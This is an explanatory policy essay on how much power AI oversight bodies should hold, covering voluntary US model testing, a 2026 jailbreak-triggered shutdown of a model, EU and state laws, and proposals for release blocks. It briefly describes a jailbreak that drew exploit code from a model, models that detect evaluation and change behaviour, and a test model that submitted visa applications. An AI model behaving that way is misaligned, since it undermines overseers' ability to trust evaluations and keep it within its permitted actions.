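# How much power to give an AI oversight body

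## What an oversight body can be empowered to do

An AI oversight body examines advanced AI systems and the companies that build them, and reports or acts on what it finds. It may be a government agency, a private institute or a committee inside a company. It mainly examines frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them, their capabilities or the developer's size. Much of the policy debate is about pre-release review, in which someone outside the developer tests or assesses a model before the public can use it.

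Supporters of such review disagree about what the reviewer should be able to do about a bad result. A body that can block a release can hold up useful products, and companies and politicians who resent the delay may weaken it. An advisory body, which can investigate, publish and recommend but cannot stop anyone, causes less resentment but is easier to ignore. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), on military uses of AI research, argues that ethics review without a right to refuse can also do harm, because a record of careful deliberation lets everyone involved feel that they have done their duty while the decision stays the same. The paper argues for a veto but concedes that hostile actors could capture it.

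### The range of powers

If a reviewer finds a serious fault in a model two days before its launch, the reviewer's powers determine what the developer must do next. The table lists possible powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the developer must do next | Cost of launching on time anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Give the reviewer the records, staff time and model access it asks for | None |
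| Publication | Nothing, though customers and journalists can now read about the fault | Some reputation |
| Recommendation | Nothing; the developer may leave advice to delay unanswered | Some reputation, and more if the fault later does harm |
| Recommendation with a duty to reply | Accept the advice, or publish reasons for refusing it | Staff time, and a refusal on the public record |
| Time-limited hold | Wait for a fixed period, then launch unless a court or higher authority has confirmed the block | A breach of the law, until the period ends |
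| Block that a higher authority can override | Fix the fault, or persuade a minister, president or court to lift the block | The time and the political or legal effort of winning the override |
| Final block | Fix the fault and apply again | A breach of the law, or a campaign to change it |

The right-hand column describes how hard it is for a decision-maker to go ahead against the body's judgment, given the delay, expense, legal consequences and damage to reputation that could follow. Overriding pure advice is very easy, and overriding a final block is very hard. The order between them is only a rough guide. A public warning from a body that customers trust may hurt a developer more than a block that a friendly minister will lift the same afternoon. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a similar logic inside firms, where a boss who would lose a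 lot by stopping a project does so only when letting it run would be worse.

With any of the first four powers, the launch goes ahead unless the developer changes its mind. A hold or a block can stop the launch even if the developer wants to proceed, so the rules have to specify whether the launch proceeds or waits if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline.

United States law has a well-developed version of the duty to reply. Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the section after it, the Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information, and may refuse only people who lack a security clearance or do not need the material. The Board cannot halt work on its own authority,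 but when it publishes a recommendation, the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board reaffirms or revises its advice. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and send it to committees of Congress. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the decision passes to the President, who must also give Congress reasons.

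One of the strongest powers an oversight body can have is what *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls approval regulation, which requires a company to demonstrate that a product is safe before a regulator lets it market the product. The paper's examples are the US agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. Under such a scheme, the developer cannot launch without approval, so the regulator does not have to find a fault before a scheduled launch in order to prevent it.

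An oversight body can also exercise control after or before launch. The US Food and Drug Administration can issue recalls, require new labels and withdraw a medical device's authorisation after it has gone on sale (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The board would approve or reject each large training run at a new level of computing power, and the use of a finished model for certain research inside the project. The proposal limits the board to technical safety as far as possible, because a body with that much control over one central project would otherwise concentrate power.

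### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Someone can hold one without the other, which they attribute mainly to differences in information.

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes one of several projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder. An informed principal chooses the project they prefer. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because the agent's favourite benefits the principal on average, while a blind choice could be far worse. So the principal's preference determines the project with probability *E*, and the agent's with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

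An example with invented numbers shows how much the two kinds of authority can differ. Suppose a reviewer with a veto understands the risks of one release in five (*E* = 0.2), while the developer understands its own model nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9). The reviewer holds all the formal authority, but its judgment decides 20% of cases and the developer's decides 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither party knows enough, and in the theoretical model nothing goes ahead, though a real developer with a launch date might not wait.

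The rubber stamp depends on the model's assumption that the agent's favourite project does the principal some good on average. This assumption suits firms better than safety review. A reviewer who thinks that an unexamined release could end in disaster will tend to refuse when it cannot tell good releases from bad ones. Ignorance can therefore push a body with a veto towards approving everything or towards blocking too much, depending on which mistake it fears more.

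Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that leave a person with formal authority but less real authority. A boss with too many subordinates has little time to learn about each project and ends up endorsing poor ones. A subordinate who wants something very different from the boss also has reason to withhold information that the boss could use to overrule the proposal, and would share more if the decision were the subordinate's own. If developers behave the same way, a reviewer that gains a veto may lose some of the openness that made its reviews useful. When interests are close, a boss's authority may instead encourage communication.

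An oversight body with little formal power can still have a great deal of real authority. When its role is purely advisory, the developer has the right to decide and the body supplies the knowledge. If a developer does not want to release a model that would help someone make a biological weapon, but cannot judge whether its model would, it has good reason to follow the advice of a competent oversight body.

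Where the overseen party is less willing to take advice, the law can make that advice harder to ignore. The nuclear safety board does not write regulations or impose penalties, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But Congress designed the Board's statute to make its advice hard for the Department of Energy to dismiss, by requiring publication, a written reply and yearly reports to Congress. GAO also cites an earlier Library of Congress study that attributed much of the Board's power to the eminence and ability of its five members. In fiscal year 2024, the Board sent the department 20 letters about safety problems, 10 of which required a report back.

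A veto needs similar support. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, an approval requirement reduces risk only if reviewers have adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. A committee with a legal veto but only two days to read a technical report lacks the necessary time.

### Stalling and being sidelined

Both sides of the debate can explain away almost any record unless they first agree on what counts as failure. Two definitions make the evidence easier to interpret.

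*Stalling* means missed deadlines, backlogs and refusals out of caution. It does not include delays in which the developer repairs a real fault, since the body exists to cause such delays. Signs of stalling would be decisions that regularly miss the legal deadline, a queue that grows while the number of applications stays flat, or refusals that the reviewer later reverses even though the product has not changed. A body that decides on time, and whose refusals hold up under later scrutiny, is evidence that a regulator can have the power to block without stalling.

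An oversight body is *sidelined* when others ignore it, bypass it, deprive it of money or members, abolish it, or capture it, so that it serves those it oversees rather than the public. Decisions that changed because of the body's findings would be evidence that it has not been sidelined, especially if the overseen party did not want to change them.

An oversight body can keep its legal powers but have too few members to use them. The nuclear safety board fell to two of its five members in January 2025 and lost its quorum. GAO warned that with only one member, the board would be unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the acting chairman's term ended that October, leaving one member.

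An oversight body's access can shrink in a similar way. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the Board's chair told Congress that the Board could not obtain unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. A right to "unfettered" access evidently needs someone willing to enforce it. A body in this position may also miss its deadlines, so a backlog sometimes occurs because the body has been sidelined rather than because it has too much power.

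Simple counts can mislead. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates who expect a refusal will not propose the project at all. A reviewer that has never blocked a release may be inattentive, or developers may be fixing faults before they submit anything. The reviewer may also be saving its refusals for the cases that matter most, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. The acceptance rate, the share of a body's recommendations that the overseen party accepts or carries out, can also mislead because a body can raise it by asking for little.

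### Why frontier models make the choice harder

Aircraft and reactors take years to design, and their regulators work on a similar timescale. AI developers move much faster. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated 12 June, compared the company's newest model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. According to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June allows the federal government to vet models for up to 30 days before release if developers choose to participate.

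The nuclear safety board's procedure would not fit into that window. The Board must show the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before it sends a recommendation. If the Secretary then takes the full 45 days to reply and 30 to confirm a rejection, the process lasts at least 105 days, plus any time the Board spends reconsidering. Mark and Scher consider approval regulation sound policy but see slow administrative procedure as one of its largest obstacles.

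Aghion and Tirole also modeled how urgency affects review. In this version of their model, the principal can start investigating only once a proposal arrives, and each day of checking loses a day of profit before a better product makes this one obsolete. The shorter the product's life, the sooner the principal stops checking and approves. A principal who trusts the agent enough approves without checking. A public reviewer does not lose those profits, so the result applies only to the extent that developers and politicians pressure it to decide quickly. Without that pressure, the reviewer can take its time, and the developer loses the profits.

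More time would help less if the tests are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic reliability evaluations of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as limited and lacking common standards. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Rost adds that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internals and training records does not solve this. The problem has no close parallel in aviation. Doubtful results make an adviser easy to ignore and force a regulator to approve or refuse on weak evidence.

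A reviewer can sometimes let a doubtful model through and correct the mistake afterwards, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026, hours after a US export-control order (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But a developer cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and switching off a hosted model does not undo what people have already done with it.

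Mark and Scher observe that governments have usually built strong regulators after a catastrophe. The US, for example, created its aviation agency after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that if an AI system is more capable than people and works against human interests, a response after the event may come too late. This is a reason to give an oversight body the power to act before a system is released. However, its reviewers would then have to predict the most serious harms when tests are least able to reveal them.

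## How frontier models are reviewed now

US law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, and the government's main testing unit examines models only with the companies' consent. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two models off the market within a day of hearing about a possible fault. Two weeks later, the White House persuaded another developer to restrict a launch. The European Union has given its regulator stronger legal powers, Britain relies on agreements with companies, and some US states require disclosure.

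### CAISI and voluntary testing

The testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. Under agreements that began in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

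Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May 2026, and the government renegotiated its two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. CAISI still had no power to demand a model or delay a launch.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working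 with other agencies, but some officials thought the order gave its existing work to a new group.

In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and cited CAISI's work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both CAISI reports cited in the letter concern DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence that publication has put much pressure on American developers. But an adviser that reports only to other officials cannot apply such pressure, and depends on those officials to act on its findings.

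### Executive Order 14409

The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the lead on reviewing frontier models to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

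*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in another way, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, would not qualify on that ground.

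The order also calls for a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

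The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, though press reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so a developer could finish the government review on time and still be weeks from a public launch. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days for the review.

If the government has not finished after 30 days, the order gives it no power to make the developer wait. A separate clause states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

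The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary system could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. The Brennan Center says the Treasury understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks in general.

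Another criticism is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise and authority to catch mistakes. Because the tests are classified, outside researchers cannot easily check the result either.

### The June 2026 shutdown

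The first serious test of this system came ten days after Trump signed the order. In April, Anthropic had introduced a model called Mythos and restricted it to selected companies because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June the company released two new versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

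Government testers had seen Fable before its launch. Anthropic's statement of 12 June lists the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute among those who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company also said the government had explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic made the weaker claim that the company had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Because the system is voluntary and has no published rules, it is hard to say what either approval or silence would have entitled Anthropic to do.

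On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. A White House official later said that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

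Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to the company's side, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw them. At about 5:20 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

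The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials told Fox Business the workaround gave Fable users the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration.

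Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion because the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. Her view gives Anthropic some outside support, but the NSA's assessment is not public. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), which proposes a statutory review agency, notes that much about the technical claims remains unclear, including whether any third party had validated them.

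Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it. Another official told Politico, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details to work with. Anthropic argued in a statement that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry, since no developer can yet prevent all such jailbreaks.

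The controls may have had a second reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why they used an export rule and why they included Mythos, which was never on general release. However, the report rests on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their discussions about the jailbreak and the controls.

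Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions on 26 June by letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

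As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give government testers staff, computing power and earlier access to its most capable models. It also reported that CAISI, the government's testing unit, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it may not have shared the concern that led to the shutdown. But strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, and the account comes from Anthropic, which does not say when CAISI reached that view.

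### The legal basis

Lutnick's first letter relied on two legal provisions. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Officials can do this in a private letter to one company, without first publishing a general rule.

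Applying these provisions to a chatbot was new in two ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

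The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that the military intelligence regulation names particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. According to the essay, the government might defend itself by saying that access could amount to handing over the technology, because foreign companies can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay argues that this defense would probably fail, because the export rules do not treat the mere possibility of access to technology as a release of it. They also exempt the machine-readable form of software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

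No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The government could therefore use the same argument again, and a company challenging it would have to start from the beginning.

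In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but Kessler said letters of this kind did not require their approval, and no interagency review had taken place.

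When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's work may therefore have informed the decision. Even so, officials outside the voluntary process decided whether Fable could stay on the market. They blocked the model after government testers had already examined it, with no published standard for what counted as unsafe and no set procedure for hearing the developer's reply.

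### Pressure on OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

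OpenAI agreed. The next day it gave access to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The restricted stage lasted 13 days. The general release came on 9 July, after OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

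Officials had no licensing power over GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had just seen what they could do to a company that resisted. One person familiar with the shutdown had already told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Kessler's testimony supports part of its case. Asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

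OpenAI may also have had other reasons to comply. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and it presented the limited launch as the best way to get to a wider one. It is impossible to tell from its decision how much of the government's influence came from the threat of export controls and how much from a shared interest in a safe release. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, officials had gained real authority over the launch without the formal authority to refuse it.

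### The unpublished framework and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. It did not release the text, the measures testers would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to obtain the framework, and the government then handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these records disclosed very little of the framework.

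The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. Without the text, they also cannot tell whether a developer in Anthropic's position would now get a clearer explanation or more time to respond.

By then Trump had created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends around 12 February 2027.

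The task force has so far concentrated on gathering information. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, and one of its vice chairs is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton also shares responsibility for following up on an accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

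### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, legal power to supervise general-purpose models. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring.

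The EU AI Act lets developers launch a model without prior approval. Those with the most capable models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

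On paper, the Commission can do in Europe what Lutnick did to Fable, but under a statute that sets out the steps in advance. The Act also gives developers procedural rights, including access to the Commission's file and a chance to be heard before it fines them.

The UK's AI Security Institute is more like CAISI. It is part of a government department and tests models before and after release, but it has no statutory right to see them. Developers give it access by agreement, as Anthropic did with Fable.

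Such access also depends on the US government when the developer is American. The June letter required a licence for any foreign person, which as written included British government testers. Conner notes that under the unpublished US framework, it is also unclear whether participating developers may share their models with other governments.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report when they launch a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not create a reviewer that can block a launch.

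*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind this design. Lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

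Disclosure helps only if someone can tell whether a company's account is true. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will depend heavily on developers for the evidence it uses to judge them.

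## The case for a power to block releases

Disclosure laws such as California's rely on developers behaving better if they have to publish their risks. Supporters of a power to block think the government must also be able to stop a release when those risks are too great. Anthropic, which the power would bind, is one supporter. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* backs the state disclosure laws but adds that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI is advancing so quickly.

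### Harm that nobody can undo

The main argument is that some harms cannot be reversed after a release. If someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, switching the model off does not help the victims. Reviewers can find some of these dangers before launch, but the developer may still want to go ahead because it disagrees with them or fears losing customers to a rival. If it rejects their advice, only a power to block the release can prevent the harm.

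The June 2026 shutdown shows that persuasion can fail, since Anthropic withdrew Fable only after it received a legal order. But the company thought the fault was minor, so the episode does not show that a developer would ignore a danger it believed was real.

It is harder to show that reviewers can spot the danger in time, because current tests are unreliable. Supporters can answer that reviewers do not need to be certain, since a mistaken release could cost far more than a mistaken delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model for a month costs $500 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the catastrophe.

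This reasoning works only if the block is short and someone uses the time to fix the fault. It could also justify blocking almost any model, since a reviewer can rarely rule out a 0.5% chance of disaster. Supporters therefore need to say when a reviewer may block a release and what ends the block.

### Anthropic's framework

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other risks worse.

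These developers would test their models, publish the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. Each would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports and publish a review of them. A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
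- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of a model already on the market.

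Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could require it to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a provisional remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of a model's risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could seek fast-track court review of its decisions.

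The company presents these enforcement measures as options that lawmakers can combine. It says lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and revisit it as models become more capable and independent evaluators gain experience.

The limit on the agency's discretion would make the evaluator very important. If government testers found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency could not act on that finding alone. Developers would also have an incentive to hire lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, or eventually do the evaluations itself.

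The framework also does not require a developer to wait for permission before releasing a model. The developer publishes the model's test results at release, while the evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly risk report. A new model could therefore reach the public before any outsider had published a judgment on it, which is a serious gap if the purpose is to prevent irreversible harm.

Anthropic later drafted a bill with a more direct way to block a release. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to block any release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely (2026) in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Anthropic had not published the full text by 23 October. Neely welcomes a test that courts can enforce but warns that companies writing their own rules tend to set standards they can meet. The bill's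 effect would depend largely on how it defines "imminent" and who has to prove the risk.

### Mandatory review before launch

The think tank Third Way wants an independent evaluation of every frontier model before the public can use it. Sexton (2026) argues in the think tank's memo, *Check Before Launch*, that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology this way. If the evaluation found a model unsafe to release, the model would stay off the market. Reviewers would consult the intelligence agencies, explain their decisions as openly as practicable and keep checking the model after launch. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get access first.

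Sexton's most important condition is that decisions to block or release a model must be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. The reviewer has to justify extending a block that expires, so a mistake or a grudge cannot keep a model off the market indefinitely. When a clearance expires, the reviewer can reconsider the model if someone has found a new way past its safeguards. But Sexton does not say in the memo how long a block should last or what should happen if it expires before the developer has fixed the fault. A clearance is also hard to reverse once the public has downloaded a model's weights.

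The memo considers having either CAISI or private auditors do the reviews. The government would license these auditors, called independent verification organisations, and developers would pay them. Sexton thinks they might be faster and less political than an agency, but could become rubber stamps for the companies that pay them.

Rasser proposes a new agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would have 30 days to review a model before release, using outside experts to check its findings. If someone reported a serious threat after launch, the agency could carry out an emergency review within 72 hours and issue a temporary order. It would then have 30 days to publish a written decision. The government would have to prove its case, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

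Seventy-two hours is very little time to test a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would only be checking a specific claim, and could compare it with results from the review it did before launch.

The agency would also have several possible responses. It could require a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, limit access if a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, and impose temporary restrictions if users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability. Only an acute national security threat would justify an emergency order. Under this scheme, Anthropic might have kept Fable online in June while it fixed the fault, but the agency would first have had to decide how serious the jailbreak was.

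Rasser expects a scheduled review to add little delay, because most of it would run alongside the developer's own testing. Sexton is less confident and notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while AI companies release new models every few months.

### What developers would tell a reviewer

When review is voluntary, the reviewer sees only what developers agree to show. If releases require approval, the reviewer can refuse to clear a model until the developer provides the missing evidence. Developers with good test results then have a reason to share them, and once they do, a rival that withholds its results appears to have bad ones.

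Aghion and Tirole's model of authority inside firms suggests that a power to block releases could discourage disclosure, because subordinates may withhold information that a boss could use to overrule them. The same power could also encourage disclosure. A developer might hand over every test the reviewer requests while its engineers stop mentioning doubts that the reviewer does not know to ask about.

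The outcome also depends on who has to prove what. Rasser would make the government prove that a restriction is necessary, so a developer could benefit from withholding evidence. Anthropic's framework avoids some of this problem by making poor access for the evaluator a violation in itself. There is little direct evidence either way. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access and more staff, but that is only one company acting under unusual pressure.

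A reviewer also needs enough people to use the information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers launch if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute says the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Rasser's agency would have a similar problem because its orders would lapse if it ran out of time. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 people, and Sexton wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

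### The veto that already exists

Sexton argues that a "standing veto" over releases is "already the status quo", though opponents of a power to block often assume that the government does not have one. The Center for American Progress agrees with Sexton, and the government's treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 supports their view. If this view is right, Congress is deciding whether to put an existing power into law.

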